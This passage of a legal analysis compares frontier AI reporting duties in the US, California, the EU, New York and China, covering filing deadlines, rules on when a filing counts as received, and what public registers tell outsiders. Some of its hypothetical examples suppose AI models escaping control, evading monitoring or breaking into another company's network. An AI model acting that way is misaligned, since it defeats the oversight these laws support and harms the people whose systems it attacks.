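The United States had a federal reporting duty for frontier developers for a little over a year. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". Until the department set its own technical criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them, including their location and computing power.

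Developers had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it against theft and sabotage, who held the model weights, and how the models had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Unlike California, the federal government asked about the weights and about training that was not yet finished.

A president needs legal authority to make private companies answer questions, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Congress passed that law during the Korean War to let the government direct industry for national defence, and one section lets the president collect information to study whether American industry can meet defence needs. Using it for AI was plausible because the armed forces were likely to depend on these models, but it tied the reports to defence, so a rule aimed mainly at consumer harm would have had a much weaker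 legal basis.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is better known for export controls, began with a pilot survey of companies. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. Reporting would have had two steps:

1. Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within the next six months.
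2. The bureau would send the company questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

If a developer decided in February to start such a run in May, it would have notified the bureau by 15 April. If the bureau had then sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would have been due at the end of the month, with the run already under way. The rule did not require the developer to wait for the bureau, and it did not empower the bureau to refuse the run.

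The US rule never became final. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction behind the proposal. The Defense Production Act was unaffected, so a later president could give a similar instruction, provided that Congress keeps renewing the Act. A filing duty based on an executive order is vulnerable because a president can end it alone, whereas California and South Korea would need their legislatures to repeal theirs.

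### Federal proposals since 2025

Congress does not appear to have enacted a replacement. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over information on request. The bill would have gone well beyond the Biden order by barring developers from deploying a model unless they complied.

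The Trump administration has treated disclosure mostly as a way to displace state laws. In a December 2025 order against burdensome state AI rules, the president told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. The order does not seem to have led to a binding filing duty so far. If it did, California's office could perhaps designate that duty under SB 53, but only if its incident reporting was about as strict as the state's and it was meant to address catastrophic risk.

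### What an informational filing changes

The main effect of filing is to commit the developer to an account of the facts as of a certain date. Suppose a company tells California in April that its internal models pose little risk of escaping control, and one escapes in June. The attorney general can compare the April summary with the company's internal test results from March and ask why they differ. If the company had filed nothing, it could describe its earlier view however it liked. SB 53 lets a developer amend an incident report when it learns more, but the original would presumably remain on file.

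A filing also gives officials a reason to ask questions, but their power to require answers varies. That power was strongest under the proposed federal rule, because the first notice existed mainly to let the bureau send its questions. In South Korea, the Act gives the minister power to investigate, though the ministry is mostly not using it during the grace period. In California, the office can write back after reading a summary, but SB 53 doesn't require the developer to reply.

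Receiving a warning also makes it hard for the regulator to claim later that it knew nothing. That may put political pressure on it to act, but SB 53 sets no deadline for its review and does not specify what it must do with a worrying report.

### The dispute over the lighter design

Supporters of informational filing can argue that it is easier to enact than stronger rules. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a broader safety bill, in 2024 after critics called its mandates heavy-handed. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes SB 53, which became law a year later, as a strategic shift from that bill. A lighter duty also suits a regulator that is still learning. An official who can't yet judge whether a model is safe would have little basis for refusing a licence, but could still notice that three companies have reported the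 same kind of failure.

Major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but the California Legislature found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail, which gave it a further reason to require reporting. A legal duty to report fixes some of these shortcomings without delaying anyone's release.

Some critics find this design too burdensome, and others find it too weak. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), a think tank's assessment of the Korean Act, takes the first view. It calls compute thresholds blunt and argues that officials should oversee how systems perform rather than collect reports on process. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* takes the second, arguing that the draft decree favoured industry so heavily that the law's regulatory functions became largely symbolic. The Korean debate over the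 decree was similarly split. In coverage collected by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025), civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry feared for its competitiveness.

BSA argues that reporting duties can reduce what companies know. If an operator must report whenever a risk it has identified comes true, it has a reason to identify fewer risks. BSA represents companies that would have to file, including OpenAI and Microsoft, so it has an interest in the argument, but the incentive is real. California's rule creates the same incentive, since a developer sends a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk and has little to send if it assesses little. The developer's published framework limits this somewhat, because it must describe how the company assesses such risks, and the company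 must follow it.

The criticism that the law is symbolic seems too strong for California, where a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework. A better criticism of SB 53 is that the state can't easily tell who should be reporting and has no express power to follow up on the reports it receives. California could fix both problems without creating a licence by requiring companies to send a short notice when they pass the threshold and to answer the state's questions, as the 2024 federal proposal would have done.

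## When a filing counts as received

The EU gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission, and from January 2027 New York will require a large developer to have a statement on file before it operates. Both rules depend on the date of the filing. If a provider uploads its notification on the last permitted day and the Commission confirms it two days later, whether the provider met the deadline depends on which event counts. Article 52 of the AI Act has no rule on this, and the rule in a Commission regulation from July 2026 may not apply to these notifications.

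On the Commission's reading, the date of receipt doesn't affect when the safety duties begin, but a late notification is itself a breach that the Commission can fine.

### Five possible dates

A single filing can have five different dates:

- **Sending:** the developer uploads or posts the document.
- **Arrival:** the document reaches the regulator's server or mailroom.
- **Acknowledgement:** the regulator confirms that it has the document. A computer can do this in seconds, while an official may take days.
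- **Completeness:** the regulator has all the information the law requires, perhaps after several rounds of questions.
- **Entry in a register:** the regulator adds the developer or the model to a list.

A filing can count as received when the developer sends it or when the regulator acknowledges it, and the choice determines who bears the risk of delay. Under the first rule, a slow server or official can't make the developer late, but the regulator may have to treat a document it never saw as filed. Under the second, the regulator knows exactly what it has, but the developer's compliance depends partly on how quickly the regulator responds.

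The date a model or developer is added to a register does not reliably show whether the developer met a deadline. Article 52(6) sets no fixed deadline for the European Commission to add a model to its published list. New York's list will name the developers "who have filed disclosure statements", so a developer must file before it can be listed.

### Receipt under the 2026 regulation

The most detailed rule is in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 14 requires people to send documents to the European Commission digitally, with a qualified electronic signature. An approved service ties this signature to a verified person, and EU law gives it the same effect as a handwritten one. An American developer whose staff have never needed one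 should probably arrange one well before a deadline.

A digital document counts as received on the day the Commission sends its acknowledgement. If a developer uploads a file on Monday and the Commission acknowledges it on Wednesday, the date of receipt is Wednesday.

Article 14 sets no time limit for the acknowledgement. Article 7 requires the Commission to acknowledge a provider's written reply to preliminary findings "without delay", but that rule covers no other documents. Preliminary findings are the provisional conclusions the Commission sends before it imposes a fine. Article 14 also leaves open whether an automatic message counts as an acknowledgement. If it does, the dates of sending and receipt will usually be the same.

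A digital document counts as not received at all in three cases:

- the document, or part of it, is unusable
- it contains a virus or another threat
- it carries an electronic signature whose validity the Commission cannot verify

A missing signature is not on the list. A provider that forgets to sign breaks the signature rule but could argue that the Commission has still received the document.

In all three cases the Commission has to tell the sender without undue delay, let it respond, and give it a reasonable time to correct the problem. Article 14 doesn't specify whether a corrected document keeps the original date. Suppose a provider uploads a corrupted file on the last permitted day and replaces it a week later. The words "deemed not to have been received" suggest that only the second upload counts, which would make the provider a week late. But a provider can always send a document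 again, so the right to correct it would add little unless correction also preserved the original date. The second argument seems slightly better where the provider acted in good faith, though the wording allows either reading.

If exceptional circumstances make digital transmission impossible or exceedingly difficult, a provider may use registered mail, and if that fails too, deliver the document by hand. The rules for paper are more generous, because it counts as received on the day of delivery. A document delivered by hand to the right office on a Monday would therefore count as received two days before one uploaded that morning but acknowledged on Wednesday.

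Article 12 applies the EU's general rules on time limits, except that a period starts on the working day after the event that triggers it.

### Whether the regulation covers compute notifications

Article 1 supports a narrow reading because it limits the regulation to evaluations of general-purpose models and proceedings that may end in a fine. A notification under Article 52 is neither. The regulation's title also refers only to "certain proceedings".

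The legal basis is a stronger argument. The European Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, which concern evaluations and fining proceedings. An implementing regulation can't go further than the power behind it, and Article 52 lets the Commission make rules only on the criteria for designating models, not on how providers notify. The law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) also describes the draft as covering evaluations and fining proceedings.

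The case for a broad reading rests on Articles 12 and 14. Article 12 covers "the time limits under Regulation (EU) 2024/1689", which is the whole AI Act, including its two-week limit in Article 52. Article 14 is just as general, covering documents or "any other information" sent to or from the Commission. Both articles are in the final chapter, "General and final provisions", where drafters often put rules meant to apply widely.

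These words still have a purpose on the narrow reading, because Article 12 would cover the time limits that the Commission sets under the AI Act when it investigates a provider or asks for access to a model. Article 1 is harder to explain on the broad reading, because the regulation would then govern a filing that providers make before any evaluation or proceeding exists.

A proceeding to fine a provider for notifying late is within Article 1, so the Commission could argue that it may use Articles 12 and 14 to decide whether the notification was late. But the regulation sets out how such a proceeding should run, and it would be a stretch to use it to define the breach as well, especially against a provider that faces a penalty.

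The narrow reading therefore looks better. No court has decided the point, and the July 2025 guidelines on notification don't settle it, because they predate the regulation by a year.

### The Commission's filing instructions

The European Commission has changed its filing instructions since the duty began. It first told providers to contact the AI Office at an e-mail address, according to a copy of its page in *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* from SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre. The Commission's current page, also titled *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, says providers "must use the EU SEND platform", a secure channel for sending documents to the Commission. The documents it lists include notifications of models with systemic risk, requests for reassessment and reports of serious incidents.

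The page's "must" is a little stronger than its legal basis. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission but doesn't specify how. If Article 14 applies to notifications, the Commission may issue technical specifications for sending documents, and the page could count as one. If Article 14 doesn't apply, the page is only an administrative instruction. A provider that e-mailed the AI Office on the last day because the platform was down could then reasonably claim to have notified the Commission, though it should still upload the document as soon as it can.

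The page doesn't make clear which event fixes the date either. However, the Commission has also used EU Send as its default channel for merger notifications since late 2023, according to Chambers and Partners' *Merger Control 2025* (2025). The merger rules refer to automated, timestamped acknowledgements. Providers of AI models may well get the same kind of message, in which case a two-day gap would be unusual.

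### A notification in November 2026

Suppose a provider learns on Monday 9 November 2026 that a planned training run will pass 10^25 FLOP. The Council's *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971) sets the general rules for counting EU time limits, including the two weeks.

1. The day of the event doesn't count, so the period starts at the beginning of Tuesday 10 November.
2. Weekends and public holidays within the period do count.
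3. Fourteen days from the start of Tuesday 10 November end at midnight at the close of Monday 23 November.

The period ends on 23 November, an ordinary Monday. If that day were a Saturday, a Sunday or a public holiday, the period would run to the end of the next working day. The provider might argue for 24 November, but that isn't safe to rely on because two weeks would then last fifteen days. The argument would be that the period ends on the same day of the week as "the day which initiates the period", and that this day is the Tuesday.

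Article 12 of the 2026 regulation leads to the same result here, because the first working day after Monday 9 November is also the next calendar day, Tuesday 10 November. The results differ when the provider learns of the crossing just before a weekend. If it learned on Friday 13 November, the general rules would start the period on Saturday 14 November and end it on Friday 27 November. Under Article 12, the period would start on Monday 16 November and end on Sunday 29 November, which would move the deadline to Monday 30 November, three days later than under the general rules.

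In the main example, the provider uploads its notification on Monday 23 November and the Commission sends its acknowledgement on Wednesday 25 November.

| Reading | Date that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The regulation doesn't cover notifications | 23 November, when the document reached the Commission | On time |
| Only Article 12, on counting time, covers them | 23 November | On time |
| Articles 12 and 14 both cover them, and the Commission must have received the notification by the deadline | 25 November, when the Commission sent its acknowledgement | Two days late |
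| Articles 12 and 14 both cover them, but sending by the deadline is enough | 23 November | On time |

On the narrow reading, "notify" has its ordinary meaning because no text defines receipt. The message probably has to reach the Commission, but the Commission probably doesn't have to reply.

The last row shows that even a provider that loses the argument about scope has a defence. Article 14 fixes the day of receipt but doesn't make every deadline depend on it. Article 7 of the same regulation requires a provider to "send" its reply to preliminary findings within the time limit, which suggests that sending is enough. The next sentence of Article 7 weakens this argument, because under it the Commission need not consider information it receives after the time limit. The provider could also argue that it would be unfair to fine it for two days that the Commission itself took, and a court would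 probably have some sympathy for that.

The 1971 regulation doesn't name a time zone, but it defines public holidays by the place where someone has to act, which suggests that Brussels time applies to a filing with the Commission. A provider in San Francisco that files at 4 p.m. on 23 November would be filing at 1 a.m. on 24 November, Brussels time.

A provider whose filing arrives on the last permitted day may still breach the duty to notify "without delay". If it had its compute estimate and method ready on 9 November but waited until 23 November for no particular reason, it has arguably done so. The cautious course is to notify as soon as the estimate is ready, count the deadline under whichever rule gives the earlier date, and check that the acknowledgement arrives before that date.

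### Merger notifications

Companies that plan a large merger often have to notify the European Commission before they complete it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/914* (2023) has a different test for receipt. A document sent digitally on a working day counts as received that day if the timestamp on an automated acknowledgement shows that it arrived that day. A notification form must also arrive before the end of the opening hours that the Commission's competition department publishes. A form that arrives on Monday evening, after those hours, counts as received on Tuesday.

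Under the merger rule, the date of receipt in the November example would be 23 November if the upload arrived during opening hours and the automatic timestamp confirmed it. An official's letter two days later would not change that date.

The two regulations list almost the same defects that prevent receipt, so the drafters of the AI regulation probably worked from the merger rules. A court could conclude that they deliberately chose a stricter rule on acknowledgement, or that they had an automatic message in mind and simply wrote a shorter sentence. The second explanation fits better with the right to correct a defective document, which the AI regulation includes but the merger rules on transmission do not.

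If a merger notification is missing material information, it takes effect only when the Commission receives the rest. Incorrect or misleading information counts as missing. A material change in the facts can also move the effective date. Companies therefore normally send the Commission a draft first (Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria, *Merger Control 2026*, 2026).

A merger-style rule would be harsh for compute notifications. Suppose our provider reported 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP on 23 November but forgot to describe how it had calculated the figure, and supplied the description on 7 December. It would then count as having notified on 7 December, two weeks late. The Commission could find some support for this in Article 52, which requires the notification to include the information necessary to show that the model meets the requirement.

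But the reason for merger law's rule doesn't apply here. A merger notification starts the time limits for the Commission's review, so the Commission needs to be able to delay them until the notification is complete. An AI notification starts no such period, because Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to respond. It makes more sense to treat our provider as having notified on time with a defective document, though the omission might be a separate breach.

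Sending drafts would be harder for AI providers too. The Commission's competition department normally takes five working days to answer a request to leave something out of a merger form, which is half of the two weeks that Article 52 allows. A provider that plans its training run months ahead could still discuss the notification with the AI Office before settling the plan.

### New York and the rule for security interests

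Section 1428, as published by the New York State Senate, requires a large frontier developer to file its disclosure statement "in the form and the manner prescribed by the office". The section has no rule on acknowledgement or acceptance. A developer that posts a letter instead of using the portal has probably not filed, because it did not use the prescribed manner. It is less clear whether a developer has filed if it uses the portal correctly and DIGIT rejects the statement days later.

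Another New York statute covers filings by lenders. A lender that takes a security interest, meaning a claim on the borrower's property in case the borrower doesn't repay, usually files a short record of it with a public office. Under section 9-516 of the Uniform Commercial Code (New York State Senate, *What Constitutes Filing; Effectiveness of Filing*), the filing is complete when the lender delivers the record and offers the fee, or when the office accepts the record. A lender that forgot the fee has therefore still filed if the office accepted the record.

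The office's refusal of a record prevents the filing from taking effect only if it is based on certain grounds, including an unauthorised method of delivery, too small a fee, and missing names or addresses. Information the office can't read counts as missing, which is similar to the EU's rule on unusable documents. A record refused for any other reason still takes effect, except against a buyer who paid for the property in reasonable reliance on the record's absence from the files.

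Suppose a developer uploads its disclosure statement on 31 December 2026, the day before the ban begins, and DIGIT rejects it on 5 January 2027. If the statement lacked an office address, the developer would have trouble under either approach, since Section 1428 requires the address and the security-interest rule, Section 9-516, also allows refusal for certain missing details. If DIGIT rejected the statement because officials disliked the developer's safety record, it would still have taken effect on 31 December under a rule like Section 9-516, but under Section 1428 DIGIT could claim that the developer had nothing on file and had operated unlawfully since 1 January.

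The developer could cite Section 9-516 as evidence of what filing ordinarily means in New York, and add that Section 1428 gives DIGIT no express power to refuse a statement. Both are good arguments, but Section 9-516 is a rule for security interests and doesn't apply directly. DIGIT could answer that the legislature wrote a detailed rule for lenders but let DIGIT work out the details for AI developers. DIGIT could, for instance, specify in its instructions that a statement counts as filed when the portal issues a confirmation. That would be a fairly ordinary use of its power over form and manner, and much easier to defend than a refusal based on safety.

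The lender's fee is part of the filing, whereas in New York, paying a share of administrative costs is a separate condition for operating.

### Receipt and the time limit for fines

Article 10 of the 2026 regulation sets a five-year limit on the European Commission's power to impose a fine. The five years run from the day of the conduct, or from the day it ends if it was continuing or repeated, even if the Commission doesn't know about it. Receipt of a provider's notification therefore doesn't start the period.

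If the notification of 23 November 2026 was late because the acknowledgement came on 25 November, the breach ended on 25 November and the Commission could fine the provider until late November 2031. If the provider had never notified the Commission, the breach would presumably have continued and the five-year limitation period would not have started. A notification can start the period only because it ends the breach, so the period would not start if the Commission learned of the model from a news report and the provider still filed nothing.

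The rule can also protect a provider that hides something. Suppose a provider files on time in November 2026 but deliberately gives a false compute figure, and the Commission discovers this in January 2032. If the false statement was a single act, the five years have already passed. The Commission would have to argue that the conduct continued for as long as the provider left the figure uncorrected. The regulation does not address that question. If the period started on discovery instead, the Commission would have until 2037.

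The Commission can restart the five-year period by requesting information or access to a model, inviting the provider to a structured dialogue, or opening a proceeding. For the late notification in the example, a request in November 2030 would give the Commission until November 2035. Further requests could extend this to late November 2036 at most, because the total can't exceed ten years. Any time during which a case about the Commission's decision is pending before the Court of Justice doesn't count towards that limit.

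To restart the time limit for a breach, an action must be part of an investigation or proceeding "in respect of any conduct listed" in the AI Act's provision on fines. It is uncertain whether a request about one breach restarts the time limit for another. The Commission's requests in August 2026 concerned safety, copyright and training data, so a provider accused of notifying late could argue that a similar request sent to it did not restart the time limit for that breach.

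## Whether a filing gives notice to the public

A large developer files its disclosure statement with DIGIT, a New York office. A hospital that buys the developer's chatbot can't see DIGIT's files, so it would be unfair to treat the hospital as knowing about the statement just because DIGIT received it.

Receiving a filing usually gives the regulator notice of it. For everyone else, notice depends on the law. In other fields, some laws bind people to records they had no way of finding, while others require that the public be able to read a record before it binds anyone. The AI laws compared here seem to have no such rule for customers, investors or injured people, and none treats a person as knowing about a filing merely because it exists. No court has yet considered whether a filing's existence should be enough. Someone who reads a public list still has actual notice of what is on it, and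 someone with good reason to look may have inquiry notice.

### Four older rules

A lender files its record of a security interest under the borrower's name so that other lenders can see that the property is already pledged. Under section 9-517 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), the record is effective even if the filing office indexes it incorrectly. Suppose a bank lends against computer chips owned by a company called Hudson Compute and files its record, but a clerk indexes it under Hutson. A second bank searches for Hudson, finds nothing and lends against the same chips. The first bank's claim to the chips still ranks ahead of the second's.

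Later lenders bear the risk of the office's mistakes, but if the first bank misspelled the debtor's name itself, its filing is usually ineffective. Under section 9-506, a filing with the wrong name is "seriously misleading", and therefore ineffective, unless a search under the correct name, using the office's standard search logic, would still find it. A missing comma often does no harm because many search systems ignore punctuation, but writing Hutson for Hudson would probably make the filing ineffective.

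Both sections help decide whose claim to the property comes first. Neither treats everyone as knowing what is in the files, and section 9-331 expressly provides that filing is not notice to some buyers, such as a person who pays for a promissory note in good faith.

Copyright law comes closer to a general rule about knowledge. Under section 205(c) of title 17 of the US Code, recording a document in the Copyright Office, such as a transfer of copyright, gives "all persons constructive notice" of the facts stated in it. This applies only if the work is registered and the document identifies it specifically enough that, once the office has indexed the document, a reasonable search under the work's title or registration number would find it. A transfer of "all our software" would probably fail this test. Section 205(c) doesn't mention indexing mistakes by the office, but a person who recorded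 a clear document could argue that a clerk's mistake shouldn't count against them, because the test concerns how the document identifies the work.

Under section 1507 of title 44 of the US Code, a document that a US agency must publish in the Federal Register, such as a rule, isn't valid against a person who doesn't actually know of it until the Register's office has received it and made a copy available for public inspection. From then on, filing is generally sufficient notice to anyone the document affects, even before it appears in print. This can be harsh, as in *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), where Idaho farmers insured their wheat with a federal agency after its local representatives told them the whole crop was eligible. A published regulation excluded most of it, and the Supreme Court held that the regulation bound the farmers even though they had never heard of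 it. However, people generally have to obey a regulation whether or not they have read it because it is law, and a company's filing about itself is not law.

Article 16 of the EU's company law directive (2017/1132) is more generous to outsiders. A company can rely on its registered documents and information against third parties only after the register has made them public, unless it proves that the third parties already knew of them. Even after publication, they don't bind a third party in transactions before the sixteenth day if it proves that it could not have known of them. If the register publishes a director's dismissal on 10 January, a supplier can use this defence for a contract the director signs on 20 January, but not for one signed on or after 26 January. Third parties may also generally rely on information that the company has not yet published, so a company can't benefit from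 its own delay.

| Rule | When a record counts against outsiders | If a search would not find it | Effect of actual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security interests, UCC 9-517 and 9-506 | On filing | Still effective if the office misindexed it; usually ineffective if the filer got the name wrong | Mostly irrelevant to which lender ranks first |
| Copyright, 17 USC 205(c) | On recordation, if the work is registered | No constructive notice if the document identifies the work too vaguely | Can defeat a later buyer of the same rights |
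| Federal Register, 44 USC 1507 | Once the document is available for public inspection | Not valid before then against people who don't know of it | Replaces publication |
| EU company registers, Directive 2017/1132, Article 16 | Once the register publishes it, with a defence for the first fifteen days | The company can't rely on unpublished information | Replaces publication |

A court could borrow one of these rules for an AI filing, but they lead to different results. Suppose a developer files with DIGIT on 4 January 2027, the hospital signs a contract on 1 February, and DIGIT forgets to list the filing until 1 March. The hospital would be treated as having notice of the filing under a rule like section 9-517, despite DIGIT's mistake, but not under a rule like Article 16. Nothing in the New York statute favours either rule, so a court has good reason to adopt neither.

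### New York's list of developers

Subdivision 6 of Section 1428, as the New York State Senate publishes it, requires DIGIT to maintain and publish a list of large frontier developers "who have filed disclosure statements". The list must omit the names and details of their contact persons. Nothing in the section makes the list notice to third parties. New York has adopted the UCC, so its legislature knows how to make a filing effective against third parties, and it used no such words here. That omission weakens the argument a developer could make that the legislature must have wanted customers to consult the list, since publishing it would otherwise have little point.

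A customer would also learn very little from the list. It shows that a company has identified itself as a large frontier developer and has filed at least once. It need not show which models the company has, how much compute it used to train them, or whether its statement is still current. A developer that filed in December 2026 and never renewed would have no current statement by 2029, but it would still count as having filed one. A bank checking that its borrower was operating lawfully would need the date of the latest filing, which DIGIT could easily add to the list but doesn't have to.

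A customer who knows only a chatbot's name might also search the list and find nothing. A developer must give every name under which it does business in its disclosure statement, but the list may contain only its legal name. The missing names wouldn't affect the developer's right to operate, because the ban in Section 1428 depends on whether the developer has a statement on file.

It is less clear who may see the rest of the statement. Section 1428 keeps only the contact details off the published list, and it doesn't make the owners' names confidential. Anyone could request the names under New York's Freedom of Information Law, which lets agencies withhold trade secrets and commercial information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. A developer could probably make that case more easily for its plans than for a list of shareholders, though the shareholders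 might object on privacy grounds. Even if DIGIT released the names to one journalist, that alone would not give other people notice of them.

### The EU's list of models with systemic risk

Article 52(6) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date. No official list seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The Commission's page for Article 52, which shows the law as amended in July 2026, links to its guidelines on general-purpose models but not to a list. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) announces a "first list" of more than 180 organisations that have signed a code on the transparency of AI-generated content. It also describes the duties of providers of models with systemic risk, but doesn't mention a list of those models.

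An unofficial website has claimed that the Commission published a first list in May 2026. Neither official page supports this, even though the enforcement announcement came out after May and would have been an obvious place to mention the list. The list may still exist, but a lawyer shouldn't tell a client that it does without being able to produce it.

Other public lists are easy to confuse with this one. Anthropic, for example, is listed as a signatory of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026). But a signature doesn't show that a company has a model in the systemic-risk class, because the European Commission lets any provider, or potential future provider, sign the code.

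For now, outsiders learn who is under supervision mostly from the press, and slowly. The Commission at first did not name the companies it had sent requests for information, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, whose headline names OpenAI and Anthropic. In its account of the first requests, Mondaq reports that the Commission had not publicly identified the recipients of the safety requests.

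Once the EU list exists, customers may find it hard to search. The European Commission treats a provider's later versions of a model as the same model, even if they have new names. If an entry gave only the original name, a customer who searched for the current one would find nothing. The Commission concedes that telling whether a release is a new model may require technical details that are not public. A customer wouldn't have those details, so a reasonable search would fail, and under a test like the one in copyright law, the customer would not have notice.

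A missing entry would also prove little. The provider might not have notified the Commission, or the Commission might have left the model out to protect a trade secret. A model released before 2 August 2025 might be missing because its provider has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

Article 52(6) has no rule on what third parties are treated as knowing, and the Commission doesn't seem to expect ordinary users to check the list. In its answers to common questions, it says that an employer that buys licences for a model already on the EU market does not have to verify that the model complies with the AI Act. It would be odd to treat the employer as knowing what is on a list it has no duty to consult. A company that builds the model into its own AI system may have duties, but those come from the rules on AI systems.

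### The EU database and China's lists

The EU will also have a public database of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must register these systems, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the duties for systems in the listed high-risk areas start on 2 December 2027. The database covers finished systems, not the models inside them. Article 71 of the AI Act requires most entries to be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. Under Article 49, entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a secure section that the public can't see, and providers register critical infrastructure systems at national level.

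Article 26(8), which concerns this database, comes closer than anything else in these laws to giving third parties notice. A public authority that finds that a high-risk system is not in the database may not use the system and must tell the provider or distributor. The word "finds" suggests that the authority must actually discover the omission. In practice, it could hardly miss one, because Article 49(3) requires it to select the system in the database and register its own use. A private hospital has no equivalent duty, which makes it harder to argue that the database gives notice to everyone.

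How complete the database is will depend partly on whether providers must register systems that are used in a high-risk area but that they have judged not to be high-risk. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement in the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the Council both kept it in their negotiating positions, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The requirement therefore probably survived. If it did, people will be able to look up a system that its provider considers exempt and question that judgement.

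China relies less on people searching for a filing. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes lists of filed algorithms and generative AI services. Article 26 of the algorithm rules also requires a provider to display its filing number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published information. When the CAC released its list of generative AI services in April 2024, it told providers of apps built on a filed service to display the model's name and number. A user who sees the number has actual notice that a filing exists, which most users would not get from a list on a government website.

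However, users don't see the security assessment behind the number and may well take the number as an official assurance that the service is good. Neither the articles on algorithm filing nor Article 17 of the Interim Measures treats users as knowing what a provider has filed.

### What a customer or an injured person can be taken to know

The possible combinations of receipt and publicity give four cases.

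| Case | Example | Business customer | Injured person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received and public | A developer on New York's list | Knows that the developer has filed, if it looked or had good reason to | Rarely has reason to look |
| Received but secret | A summary of internal risks sent to California | Knows nothing from the filing | Knows nothing from the filing |
| Public but never filed | A compute figure on a developer's website | Knows the figure, if it read the page or had good reason to | Rarely has reason to look |
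| Neither received nor public | A startup's unreleased model | Knows only what other facts reveal | Knows only what the harm itself reveals |

Suppose first that the hospital's supplier is on New York's list, and the hospital later claims it never knew the supplier trained frontier models. A court would ask what the hospital actually knew and what it had reason to find out. A purchasing department that routinely checks its suppliers would struggle to explain why it missed a public list. But the supplier could prove little else with the list. If the chatbot recommended a fatal dose, the list would not show that the hospital knew the chatbot was unreliable, because it contains nothing about reliability.

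A patient who took the wrong dose had even less reason to read the list beforehand. The list could matter afterwards, because many time limits for bringing a claim depend on what the injured person should have known. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, gives a person three years to sue from the day they knew, or should reasonably have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable company. If the patient knew which model was involved, the EU list could help show that they should have identified its provider. It wouldn't show that the model was defective, since a model in the systemic-risk class can work properly.

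Investors are in a similar position. In *Merck v. Reynolds* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that the two-year limit for a securities fraud claim starts when an investor discovers the facts of the violation, or when a reasonably diligent investor would have. Having a reason to investigate is not enough to start it. An entry on New York's list shows only that a statement exists, so it would rarely reveal that the statement was false.

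A secret filing can't sensibly count as constructive notice to the public. Suppose a developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary saying that one of its internal models sometimes evades monitoring. State officials then know, but SB 53 exempts the summary from the public records law, so a hospital that is the developer's customer can't get it from the state. The developer can't claim that its customers knew because the state did. Filing with one regulator doesn't give notice to a foreign one either, so a summary sent to California would not make the European Commission aware of the model.

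A customer can still learn some of the same facts directly from the developer. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that in the EU, a provider must give documentation to companies that build AI systems on its model, even if they do not ask for it. This includes the model's intended tasks, its technical specifications and the origin of its training data. A hospital that only buys licences for its staff may not get these documents, but one that builds a triage system on the model would, and a court would probably be unsympathetic if it had not read them.

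Complaints to the regulator don't inform the public either. The AI Office has opened a channel for companies to report the provider of a model they build on, and the European Commission promises to keep the information confidential. A hospital could therefore buy a model without knowing that ten others had reported the same fault in it.

In the third case, the information is public but the developer has not filed it, which may be lawful. California requires a large developer to publish its safety framework on its own website, and the EU requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Mondaq reports that the Commission wants these summaries partly so that copyright holders can find out whether a company may have used their work. A novelist who reads her book's title in a summary has actual notice. If she never reads it, the provider might argue years later that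 she should have, and that her time to sue has run out. She could reasonably reply that nobody can be expected to read the summaries of dozens of models, but the outcome would depend on national time limits because the AI Act doesn't address the point.

The failure to file may also be a breach. Suppose a developer states on its website that it trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but the developer is not on New York's list. A hospital that sees both facts has reason to ask why. It can't conclude that the developer is breaking the law, because the developer's group revenue may be below $500 million or the list may be out of date. A public statement doesn't replace the filing, although it may inform the regulator. Article 52(1) makes this fairly clear for the EU, since it provides for the Commission "becom[ing] aware" of a model that nobody has notified.

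In the fourth case, such as the California startup with an unreleased research model, nobody outside the company has notice unless there is an incident. If the model breaks into another company's network, the victim may detect the intrusion and then has good reason to investigate, but no register would show whose model was responsible. The victim may depend on the developer to admit it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, or on its own investigators.

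### Trade secrets and security

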